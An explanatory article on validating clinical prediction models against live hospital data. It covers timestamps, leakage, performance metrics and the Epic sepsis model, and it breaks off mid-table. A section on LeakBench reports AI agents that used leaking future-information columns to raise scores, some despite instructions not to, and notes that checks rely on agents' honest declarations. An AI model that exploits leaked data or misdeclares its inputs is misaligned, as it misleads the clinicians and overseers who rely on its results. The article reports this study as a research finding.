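# Validating Clinical AI Under Real Data and Operating Conditions

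## What clinical models are tested on and what they meet in use

A clinical prediction model is an equation or computer program that takes facts about one patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or an X-ray, and returns the probability that a disease is present or that a particular event will follow. Before a hospital relies on such a model, someone has to measure how good its predictions are. Most of this work is laboratory validation, in which a team runs the finished model on stored, curated data, away from the service that will use it. The data are retrospective, meaning that someone extracted them after the care episode had ended, when the record already included later corrections and additions. The record a researcher studies therefore differs slightly from what a doctor or a model could have read on the day.

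In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman is on her third day after bowel surgery, and a model estimates her risk of deteriorating within 24 hours at 06:00 each morning. A live feed sends her data to the model. Her data also go to a research data warehouse, a database that the hospital copies from its working systems with a delay and cleans for analysis. Four months later, a researcher extracts the records of her stay from the warehouse to test the same model.

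| Item | Live record at 06:00 | Warehouse copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at 02:00 | Blank; the nurse types it in at 07:10 | 88/50, stamped 02:00 |
| White cell count, blood taken at 04:30 | Blank; the laboratory files it at 06:40 | 19.2, stamped 04:30 |
| Potassium, previous evening | 7.9, from a damaged sample | 4.6, the laboratory's later correction |
| Antibiotic order | Start at midnight | Start at 14:00, after the surgeon changed the plan |
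| Weight | Blank | 81 kg, entered at noon |
| Diagnosis of sepsis | Absent | Present, attached to the whole admission |

Most of these rows have real counterparts at the University of Michigan. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes both routes there for a model that predicts a hospital-acquired bowel infection. Software copied most of the health record every night into one database and later into the warehouse, so an entry took between a day and a week to arrive. The team built a separate live feed with a lag of under eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, because staff may enter non-urgent information at any point in the shift. Clinicians could backdate vital signs. The flag that marks a result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, and the start and end dates of drugs changed with the treatment plan. The code that classes someone as an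 inpatient could also change during the stay, so a researcher and a live system may not pick out the same patients. Most edits came within 30 days of discharge.

Diagnoses become available even later. In MIMIC-IV, a public research database of hospital stays, diagnosis codes have no timestamp, and coders typically assign them at discharge, according to *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026).

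The warehouse copy is fuller in other respects, but it no longer contains the false potassium of 7.9 that was among the live model's inputs when it made its prediction.

### Event time, availability time and prediction time

Each entry in a patient's record has an event time, when something happened to the patient, and an availability time, when a clinician or a model could first read the entry. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for converting hospital records into research data, stores the two separately. For a laboratory result in MIMIC-IV, the event time is when the specimen was collected and the availability time is when the result entered the database. In one of the paper's sample histories, a thyroid test has an event time 40 hours after admission and an availability time eight hours later. In another, the result of a lung washing entered the record two months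 after the sample was taken.

Prediction time is when the model produces a given output. An entry is a fair input only if its event time and its availability time are both at or before the prediction time. The woman's white cell count is not a fair input because, although its event time (04:30) meets this rule, its availability time (06:40) does not.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, divide the interval further, into collection, result generation and visibility to clinicians, and note that these can be hours apart. In their example, which also has a 06:00 cut-off, reviewers judging a patient's recovery after pancreatic surgery see only the drain volumes and laboratory results available by then. A database that stores only collection times cannot show which results were available by the cut-off, however accurate its values are.

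### Kinds of validation

Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its training data. Developers either hold back some patients' data for testing or repeat the whole training procedure on resampled versions of the data. External validation applies the unchanged model to patients whose data were not used to develop it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) divides external validation into geographic validation, at another place, and temporal validation, usually at the same place in a different period.

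Studies use validation terms differently, so a reader has to check what each team did. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) classifies a split by date or by hospital within one dataset as internal validation. "Validation data" is more ambiguous, since in machine learning it can mean either the data for tuning a model or the data for judging it. For that reason, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline, uses "evaluation data" instead.

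In prospective validation, a team freezes the model and runs it on new patients as their data arrive. If clinicians do not see the outputs, this is a silent trial. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) places silent trials between development and full clinical use.

Internal, external and temporal validation normally use warehouse data or something close to it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer et al., 2024) states that most external validations use data that were already available or easy to collect locally, and that a new prospective study may take a good deal of time and money. A team that runs a prospective study by recruiting patients and filling in research forms may produce an excellent dataset, but those forms are not the data feed the model will use in practice.

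This is why a problem in the data pipeline, the chain of systems that records, stores, transforms and delivers data to the model, can survive several rounds of validation. Suppose the model for the woman after bowel surgery leans on the sepsis code. An external test at a second hospital reads that hospital's warehouse, where coders also attached diagnoses after discharge. A temporal test reads the original warehouse one year on. Both tests change the patients and both keep the settled record, so both can return a reassuring figure for a model whose main input will be blank at 06:00. (A temporal test that ran up to last week would catch a few unsettled entries, more or less by accident.)

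External validation exposes other faults. Scanners, assay kits and ways of taking blood pressure differ between sites, and a model that depends on one site's equipment or methods may do badly at the next. A more useful check for the pipeline is whether all predictors are available at the time the model is intended to be used, a question that Riley and colleagues reprint from PROBAST, a tool for judging bias in prediction studies. A warehouse table alone is not enough to tell, because a value that arrived immediately looks the same in it as one that arrived a month later.

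### What the performance figures measure

Most of these models return a probability, and a hospital turns that into an alert by choosing a threshold. In *TRIAGE*, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a screening test on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a heart disorder. The test flags 160 of those 200 and 100 of the 800 who are well.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 160 of 200, or 0.80.
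- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves alone: 700 of 800, or 0.875.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 160 of 260, or 0.62.

PPV depends on how common the condition is. If only 40 of the 1,000 have the disorder, the same sensitivity and specificity give 32 correct alerts and 120 false ones, a PPV of 0.21. When the disorder is more common in the test set than on the ward, the test PPV will therefore overstate how often alerts on the ward are correct.

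The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients have the outcome, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three do not, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. All but the pair scored 0.4 and 0.7 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

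AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so the predicted probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the resulting probabilities would be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk.

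Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients assigned a 20% risk will have the outcome. The five scores above add up to 2.4 expected events, and two occurred, so that model's predictions are slightly too high on average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so statisticians prefer to plot observed against predicted risk across the whole range.

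The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. For the five patients it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5, or 0.19. Predicting the observed rate of 40% for all five would score 0.24, so the model does modestly better. Dividing the model's probabilities by 100 raises its Brier score to 0.39 but leaves its AUROC at 0.83. The score from predicting the observed rate for everyone depends on how common the outcome is (0.25 when half the patients have it, 0.09 when one in ten does), so raw Brier scores from different groups are hard to compare.

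Researchers disagree about the AUROC when outcomes are rare, as they often are in hospital prediction. Fazilati and colleagues warn that it can look optimistic. Van Calster and colleagues say it is not misleading, because it measures how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome and should not be expected to account for false alarms. Their argument about what the AUROC means is stronger. But when the outcome is rare, a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts, so a ward needs to know the PPV at the threshold it will use.

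### Four ways a laboratory test overstates performance

**Inputs that would not exist yet.** Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that the model would not have in real use. For example, a model that uses the sepsis code ranks septic patients near the top in warehouse data, but on the ward at 06:00 no patient has the code yet. *bioLeak* (2026) lists less obvious forms, including preprocessing steps that draw on future observations, and inputs such as drugs or procedures that follow from the diagnosis the model is meant to predict. Experienced teams make these mistakes. An earlier version of the event-graph model, which predicts death in intensive care, used the total length of the stay as an input, which nobody knows until the patient leaves the unit.

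Clinical notes are harder to check for leakage. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) lists as a risk that notes may describe decisions before anyone carries them out. But if a doctor wrote at 05:00 that she meant to start antibiotics, the model could have read the note at 06:00, so using it is not a leak by the definition above, though it poses a different problem.

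A model's prediction can come too late to be useful if it relies on recognition proxies, which are recorded actions that suggest clinicians already suspect the condition. For example, a blood culture order placed at 05:20 is a legitimate input at 06:00, but a score that rises because of the order reflects a suspicion the doctor already has. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on shortcuts, stress that leakage checks pass such inputs because the timestamps are valid. Deleting the orders from the data doesn't fully solve the problem, since a worried nurse also measures blood pressure more often. Clinical judgment can also affect how the outcome is defined. If a study dates sepsis from the first dose of antibiotic, a warning one hour earlier counts as an hour's notice, although the doctor may have decided to give the antibiotic before the warning appeared.

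Test cases can be too similar to training cases. If one patient contributes a scan to the training set and another to the test set, the model can score well by recognizing that patient. The TRIPOD+AI guideline therefore asks for no overlap in participants. Even when a random split keeps each patient in one set, both sets share the same months, staff, machines and ordering habits, while a model in use always works on later patients. Collins and colleagues, in their *BMJ* series, object to researchers calling the two sets "independent", and add that a team can repeat a random split until it gets a result it likes.

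Curated archives tend to leave out blurred images and half-empty records. If a model is both trained and tested on these archives, the results overstate how well it will perform in use. A model trained on rougher measurements can instead perform worse when validated on better ones, as Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2023. Tests on stored data also have no deadlines or staffing limits, so they count every correct alert as a success, including one that would reach the ward after the morning round or one ranked fortieth on a list when the nurses have time for twenty.

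## Rebuilding the record as it stood at the moment of prediction

A team can remove most future information from a test using stored data alone, before any live trial begins. The fault is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 17 research fields in which people had found leakage of one kind or another, affecting 294 papers. For a hospital record, the repair has four steps:

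1. Fix the prediction time.
2. List every input with its event time and its availability time.
3. Keep an entry only if both times fall at or before the prediction time.
4. Audit the dataset that results.

The third step takes a line of code, but the second takes most of the effort because a hospital database can hold several timestamps for the same event, often with no labels to distinguish them.

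### Fixing the prediction time

The prediction time should be a moment when the hospital will run the model. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can name emergency patients' diagnoses, and cuts each record off at hospital admission. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose model generates possible continuations of an intensive care stay, cuts the record off 24 hours after the patient enters the unit. A model that runs every morning, or whenever a new result arrives, has many prediction times per patient, and the rule applies separately at each one. In the invented case of the woman recovering from bowel surgery, the model could fairly use the white cell count at noon but not at 06:00.

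A phrase such as "at admission" does not specify the prediction time precisely enough. In EarlyDx, only 16% of encounters have any laboratory result before the cut-off, because most results for admitted patients are timestamped at or after it. Moving the cut-off by an hour or two could give a model much more data, and a reader comparing two published scores "at admission" would not know whether their cut-offs differed.

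Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise teams to define the prediction time in advance and then check whether each candidate input would be known by then. Davis and colleagues, in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), think the usual "no time machine" rule is too simple. They want developers to also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and they describe real clinical models in which some leakage of outcome information was appropriate. For example, whether to keep an order that reflects a clinician's suspicion as an input depends on what the alert is for.

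### Finding both times for every input

One blood test can have five timestamps: when the doctor orders it, when the nurse plans to draw the blood, when the nurse draws it, when a preliminary result appears and when the laboratory validates the final one. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the result time for inputs and the collection time for outcomes. Suppose a study defines kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, and blood drawn at 05:00 shows the rise, but the laboratory files the result at 07:00. A model running at 06:00 cannot have that result. But the injury was already present at 05:00, so a study that dates it from 07:00 would wrongly credit the model with an hour's warning.

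Nursing entries are harder to place in time. In an example from the same guide, a nurse types in a wound observation at 10:13 and gives 08:20 as the time of the visit. Some software fills in a planned time by default, so a task done at 09:12 and typed in at 11:31 is stamped 08:00:00. A column with a large share of times exactly on the hour is therefore suspect, and it may even include planned tasks that were never done. If such a column is worth keeping, Albu and colleagues suggest moving each entry's timestamp to the end of the nursing shift.

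They treat entries without a recorded time in the same cautious way, placing diagnosis codes at the end of the admission and pharmacy orders that have a date but no hour at the end of that day. A looser alternative is to assign a typical hour, such as noon if nearly all orders come in before noon. Under the cautious rule, a model that runs daily at 06:00 would not receive an antibiotic order dated Tuesday until Wednesday's run. This prevents the model from receiving information too early, though it may also withhold some that was already available.

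Some inputs have no timestamp because they seem not to need one. Age and sex are safe enough without one, but the event-graph model of intensive care deaths also used total length of stay, which is unknown until the stay ends. A first audit, of input timing, removed diagnosis codes and restricted vital signs, laboratory results and drugs to the first 48 hours. Length of stay was stored with age and sex in the visit-level data, and only a second audit, of the model's other features, found it. An input calculated from several entries, such as a severity score, becomes available only when the last of those entries does.

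The model may also receive an entry later than the staff do. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a UCLA study of a model that predicts death after surgery, extracted the model's variables every six hours, and this schedule accounted for most of the delay. If the extraction ran at 06:00 and 12:00, a doctor could read a result filed at 06:40 immediately, but the model would not receive it until 12:00. A validation study should apply the model's delay rather than the staff's.

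### Applying the rule to two patients

In EHR2Trace, Yang and colleagues apply the rule automatically. The entries below come from the histories of two patients in a public sample of MIMIC-IV, with times in hours since admission.

| Entry | Event time | Availability time | Prediction time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1: dose of ceftriaxone, an antibiotic | 4.37 | 4.38 | 44.08 | Keep |
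| Patient 1: pharmacy record for docusate, a laxative | 12.32 | 12.32 | 44.08 | Keep |
| Patient 1: thyroid test | 40.10 | 48.07 | 44.08 | Withhold |
| Patient 1: vitamin B12 test | 40.10 | 48.07 | 44.08 | Withhold |
| Patient 2: lung washing | 553.87 | 2012.72 | 1283.29 | Withhold |

The thyroid test passes the first half of the rule, since its event time of 40.10 is before the prediction at 44.08, but fails the second, since the result wasn't available until 48.07. A filter on event time alone would have given the model a hormone level four hours before anyone in the hospital could read it. For the lung washing, the prediction came a month after the sample and a month before the result.

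The laxative entry is harder to handle. Both of its times are early enough for the filter to keep it, but its status is "Discontinued via patient discharge", which could not have been known at hour 12 or hour 44 of a 75-hour stay. The pharmacy system presumably created the row at hour 12 and filled in the status when the patient went home. Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their system stores one availability time for a whole entry and does not track the times of individual fields or later revisions. This would not affect a model that uses only counts of drug codes, but giving the status text to a language model would reveal that the patient left alive.

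Missing availability times are a larger gap. When the source has none, EHR2Trace substitutes the event time and attaches a flag. In the three datasets that Yang and colleagues converted, it did this for 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in an extract from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. In practice, the two-part rule filters the Colorado data by event time, and a paper that reported "availability filtering" on them without giving the share of assumed times would mislead readers.

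### Auditing the result

Albu and colleagues describe a replay test that suits any model with regular prediction times. A programmer runs a complete admission through the data preparation code and saves the inputs it produces for, say, hour 24, then runs the code again on the same admission truncated at hour 24. If the two sets of inputs differ, some step, perhaps an average taken over the whole stay or a faulty join between tables, is using data from after hour 24. The test finds errors in the code but not in the timestamps, so if the warehouse dates a late entry too early, both runs will include it and their inputs will still match.

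Other checks catch some of what replay misses. One is to train a quick model and see which inputs matter most. If a history of bloodstream infection is the strongest predictor of bloodstream infection in the current admission, the "history" may well include the current admission. Someone can also read a random sample of admissions in time order, looking for impossible sequences such as intensive care measurements before the patient reached intensive care. Ramadan and colleagues suggest plotting each patient's timeline by storage time, so that clinicians can see when each entry became available. They also want every article to include a short variable availability statement that gives the source and timing assumptions for each class of input.

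Yang and colleagues tested their checks by planting 28 errors in the data. The full set of 55 checks found all 28, but only 13 were found after removing the 21 checks that compare one stage of the conversion with another. The OHDSI Data Quality Dashboard, a widely used open-source tool, found five of the nine planted errors that reached the tables it inspects. Because the same people designed the errors and the checks, the perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would catch errors nobody thought of. The drop from 28 to 13 is better evidence, and it suggests that a dataset can look clean when inspected on its own and still disagree with its source.

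### How far leaked inputs inflate a score

Yang and colleagues also measured how the two-part timing rule affects a model's apparent accuracy. They took 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, each with a first admission of at least 72 hours, and predicted death in hospital or within a day of discharge, which happened to 3.2% of them. The model was a logistic regression on counts of each patient's codes. One version of the data followed the rule. Another dated every diagnosis from the stay to the moment of admission, as happens when someone converts a table of untimed discharge codes and has to give them a date. The patients, outcomes and fitting procedure stayed the same.

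At six hours after admission, the AUROC was 0.829 with availability filtering and 0.965 with backdated diagnoses. A hospital that trained the model on backdated data would lose much more than this difference of 0.136 when it switched the model on, because the diagnoses would be missing from live records. The team therefore ran a cross-test, training the model on backdated histories and testing it on properly filtered ones.

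| Training data | Test data | AUROC at 6 hours | AUPRC at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Availability-filtered | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| Availability-filtered | Availability-filtered | 0.829 | 0.222 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing scores the prevalence, here 0.032.

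Between the first and second rows only the test data change, and the AUROC drops by 0.323, which is how much the backdated test overstated the model's performance. Between the second and third rows only the training data change, and the AUROC rises by about 0.19, which is how much performance the model lost by training on backdated data. It had learned to rely on codes for conditions that coders recorded after discharge, and when those codes were absent, its weights on the remaining inputs were wrong. A simple comparison of the first and third rows gives 0.136, the first figure minus the second.

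A team that finds leakage in its test data therefore has to filter its training data and retrain, as well as clean the test set. Cleaning the test set alone would have given 0.642 and might have ended the project, whereas retraining on filtered data gave 0.829. Even at 48 hours, with more data available, the model trained on unfiltered data reached only 0.694, compared with 0.863 for the model trained on filtered data.

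The study includes only patients who stayed at least 72 hours, and at hour six nobody knows which patients will stay that long, so the 0.829 is still not a forecast of performance on a ward.

Ramadan and colleagues show how high a model can score using diagnosis codes alone. They trained three standard models to predict death in hospital from these codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, on 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The AUROCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. Among the codes with the largest effects were cardiac arrest (odds ratio about 220), brain death (113) and an encounter for palliative care (98). Most of these codes describe death or the decision to stop trying to prevent it, so they hardly predict it.

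The same team then checked how often researchers do this. They searched for prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year and read the first 100. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite warnings in both databases' documentation. The count does not measure how serious the error was in each study. Codes for long-standing diabetes probably do little harm, and a study that mixes codes with hundreds of other inputs may rely on them less. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies using private hospital data, which has thinner documentation, do no better, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

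A popular remedy is to keep only diagnoses with a "present on admission" flag. Ramadan and colleagues advise against it because coders attach the flag after they have assigned the codes. The flag establishes that the patient had the condition on arrival, but not that anyone knew about it then, which is what matters for the model.

### When the correction changes little

Diagnosis codes are an extreme case, and some timing errors hardly matter. Lyu and colleagues built TWICE from the records of 236,906 intensive care stays at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and used 213,265 of them for training. In their data, each clinical note has a marker with the time of the service it describes. For 10.15% of notes, that time was before the note was created, which clearly breaches the availability rule. They moved every marker to the time the first version of the note was filed and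 reran a conventional comparison model on 44 prediction tasks. The mean AUROC fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434. Across all 47 tasks, 24 scores fell, 21 rose and two stayed the same, much as might happen if they had fitted the same model twice. They kept the original times for their reported results.

This result does not show that note times are unimportant. The markers in TWICE record only that a note of some type exists, and nine in ten already had an acceptable time. The diagnosis codes, the entries that could have seriously distorted the results, were already placed at the time of discharge. Lyu and colleagues ran the check only on the comparison model, not on TWICE, which reads events in sequence and may be more sensitive to their order.

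Li and colleagues filtered the main EarlyDx dataset on event time, but they report that laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after the event time and radiology reports a median of 1.8 hours after. They acknowledge that the dataset therefore contains somewhat more than anyone could have read at admission. In EHR2Trace, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained with event-time filtering came within 0.012 AUROC of one trained with availability filtering when both were tested on properly filtered data.

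These cases differ partly in whether the delay pushes an entry past the prediction time. If a laboratory files the results of a 04:30 blood draw at 06:40, a model that runs at 06:00 has none of that morning's results, while one that runs at 08:00 has them all. If draws were spread evenly over the day, a delay of 1.2 hours would remove about a twentieth of the laboratory results from a model that summarizes the past 24 hours, though these would be the newest ones. Discharge codes aren't available until the stay ends, so they are missing at every prediction time during the stay.

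The effect of a late entry also depends on its content. A late potassium often resembles the previous one, which the model already has. A radiology report may state the diagnosis explicitly, and a code for brain death is close to being the outcome. A very late entry that is nearly equivalent to the outcome will invalidate a test, while a slightly late one that is nearly redundant will have no detectable effect. Albu and colleagues likewise allow that some small leaks may do little harm, but they advise teams to handle the times correctly from the start. Where a database has both times, running the test under both filters takes little extra work, and the difference is worth reporting even when it is 0.001.

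### What storage has already lost

The rule works only if the database still holds what it held at the prediction time, with the right timestamp, and often it doesn't. Albu and colleagues note that the timestamp in an extract may be the time of the last modification, that most record systems keep no full history of changes, and that data engineers rarely extract the history even where it exists. A single laboratory result may be entered as a preliminary value, updated, validated by a technologist and then validated by a biologist.

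The woman in the invented example had a false potassium of 7.9 in the evening. Suppose the laboratory corrected it to 4.6 at 09:00 the next morning. If the warehouse keeps the time of the last change, the rule excludes the potassium from the 06:00 prediction. If it keeps the time of the first filing, the rule includes the potassium as 4.6. The live model would have received 7.9, which no filter can recover from a table that contains only the final value. Such corrections are rare, according to Albu and colleagues, but they are likely to matter in the kind of case that would set off an alarm.

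Measuring how much a record keeps changing requires comparing saved copies. *Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* (Liu, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 copies of Yale New Haven Health's clinical warehouse from July to November 2024 and 22 daily copies from April and May 2025. The warehouse held records for about 2.4 million patients. From one day to the next, a median of 642 patients had a new identifier, 488 had altered demographic details, 118 disappeared from the warehouse and 70 had their records merged with another patient's. Among demographic details, race changed most often, at a median of 411 patients between copies, followed by ethnicity at 119.

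Discharge times and statuses took about four to seven days to settle, but a team that checked for stability after a week would have missed a later change. On 2 May, twenty days after the first daily copy, the number of outpatients with a changed discharge status rose from roughly 2,200 to 6,300. Liu and colleagues think this may reflect a monthly update.

In validation, later changes to discharge data mainly affect outcomes. Many studies use discharge status to determine whether the patient died, and discharge time determines the length of stay and the start of the readmission window. A team that scores its predictions the morning after discharge will therefore score some of them against wrong outcomes. Validation needs inputs as they stood at the prediction time, but outcomes taken after the record has stopped changing.

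When an identifier changes, a prediction saved under the old one won't match an outcome saved under the new one. Liu and colleagues considered the identifiers too unreliable for following patients, so they matched patients by sex, date of birth, race and ethnicity. Many of the 2.4 million patients must share all four, and race is the field that changes most, so the counts of altered and deleted patients are approximate. The study also covers only one health system and leaves out laboratory results, vital signs and notes, which are most of what a bedside model uses, so it doesn't measure how quickly those data stop changing.

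### Snapshots, logs and masking

The Yale method is also a remedy, because a hospital that saves a dated copy of its data every day can later test a model on the copy from the day before each prediction, errors included. The hospital has to start saving copies before it needs them. If a value is entered at 08:00 and corrected at 15:00, copies taken at midnight show only the corrected value. A copy of the data warehouse is also as out of date as the warehouse itself, which lagged by a day to a week at the University of Michigan. Even so, a few weeks of copies are enough to measure how late each kind of entry usually arrives. A team can then apply those delays to ten years of older records that have no availability times, assuming that staff documented at the same pace ten years ago.

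Logging the model's inputs settles questions that timestamps can't. Each time the live system makes a prediction, it saves the exact values used, including any effects of the extraction code, unit conversions and delays. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that the distributions of some inputs differed in production even after careful mapping of stored inputs to live ones. A hospital can start logging as soon as the live feed exists, even before the model is finished or any clinician sees a prediction. But the log contains only the inputs that someone chose to feed in, so if a later model needs a different laboratory test, the log won't have it.

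When there are neither snapshots nor logs, a team can still mask values in the stored test set. It measures how often each input is present in the live feed at prediction time, then blanks out stored values until each input is present equally often in the test set. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, a London study, preassessment and booking form data were 85–95% complete in the stored records but 45–55% complete live. To bring an input down from 90% to 50% complete, a team would delete four of every nine recorded values and rerun the unchanged model.

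The hard part is deciding which values to delete. Random deletion assumes that lateness is unrelated to the patient, but on most wards the two are probably related. Forms for a planned operation may be complete days ahead, while those for an emergency arrive after the patient has left the operating theatre. Deleting within groups (by ward, by route of admission, by hour of the day) matches the real delays more closely. Blanks also need interpreting, since an empty diagnosis field can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody has filled it in yet. Masking can only remove values, so it won't restore an error, such as a false potassium of 7.9, that the live model would have received but that has since been removed from the record.

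A sensible minimum for a team with old data and no copies of the record as it stood would be to filter data by when they became available, where that time exists, place untimed entries at the end of their period, and mask inputs that a few weeks of live feed show to be incomplete. The result is still an estimate, but a more realistic one than the warehouse gives by default.

### When software chooses the inputs

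The modeler who has to respect the availability rule is increasingly an AI agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents patient data and asked them to build a model that predicts death in hospital. Some columns held information that nobody could know at the prediction time, such as length of stay, procedures performed and complications that developed after admission.

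When told only to maximize the AUROC, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each used a leaking column in 10 of 10 runs. When also told to predict at admission and use no later information, neither did so in any of 10 runs. A chat session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaks with or without the added instruction. Older models followed that instruction less reliably. In August 2026, an agent based on an earlier DeepSeek model still leaked in 9 of 10 runs despite the instruction, and one based on GPT-4o did so in 4 of 10, although Bao and colleagues have no full logs of those runs.

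The unconstrained agents broke no rule, since nobody had told them when the prediction would be made. A simple selection procedure with no language model, which adds whichever column improves the score most, picked the same leaking columns, so the cause lies in the objective. For the current models, stating the prediction time was enough to fix the problem. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only ten runs per condition, and zero leaks in ten is statistically compatible with a true leak rate as high as 31%.

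Watching the AUROC would not have exposed the problem, because on MIMIC-IV the leaking inputs raised it by only 0.07, though they raised the AUPRC by 0.38. Deaths are rare there, at 2.0% of admissions, and a model can already rank most survivors below most deaths without the leaking inputs, so the AUROC has little room to rise. Asking the agent to maximize AUPRC instead does not fix the problem. When Bao and colleagues did this with the simple selection procedure, it chose every leaking column in all ten runs, as it had before.

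A provenance check worked. It requires a declared list of the source columns from which the agent computed each column, and it accepts a column only if every source was available at the prediction time. A column with no declared source fails. Bao and colleagues compared this check with a list of forbidden column names. Both caught the leak in all ten runs under the original column names. When the leaking columns were given harmless-sounding names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay, the list caught the leak in none of the ten runs, while the provenance check still caught it in all ten.

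The check relies on what the agent declares, so it would miss a false declaration. It also depends on a person having correctly decided when each source column becomes available, and here LeakBench is open to the objection that Ramadan and colleagues raise. For its Chinese hospital data (1.94 million admissions from 14 hospitals), Bao and colleagues treat diagnoses flagged as present on admission as fair inputs at admission. If coders in those hospitals add the flag at the end of the stay, as American coders do, then some models that LeakBench certifies as free of leakage still use information from after the moment of prediction.

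## Scoring only the predictions that could still change care

Recognition proxies, such as an order for blood cultures, pass the availability rule, so a model can use only data available at the time of prediction and still add nothing to what doctors know. A test that counts such predictions as successes overstates how much the model would help.

Sepsis is probably the best-documented case. It is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. Clinicians usually begin treatment by ordering blood cultures, which test for bacteria; a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen; antibiotics; and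 intravenous fluids. Hospitals record the time of each order, so researchers can use it as a recognition proxy.

Staff activity can predict outcomes without any measurements of the patient. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which the models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, those models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

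### The early Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells the record software that about half of American hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a score of 6 or more, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, 183 (7% of all patients with sepsis) had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660, nearly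 four in five of those flagged, had received timely antibiotics anyway.

Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis differed in what it counted as sepsis and when, but did not call it wrong. Because the patients, the definition and the onset time all changed between the two tests, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

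The Michigan result fits a wider pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three studies of the Epic sepsis model, covering 922,754 encounters, and reports an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied between sites far more than chance would explain. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

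### How dozens of scores become one

A model that scores a patient every 20 minutes produces nearly 300 scores over a four-day stay, but an AUROC calculated per hospitalization needs one score per stay. The usual choice is the highest score before some cut-off time. This makes practical sense because an alert fires the first time the score passes a threshold, so the highest score shows whether the patient would have triggered one.

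The cut-off then matters a lot. In this invented example, only patient A develops sepsis. Patients B and C have no onset time, so their whole stays count in every column.

| Highest score | Before the first order for A | Before A meets the sepsis criteria | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A (sepsis) | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| Patient B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
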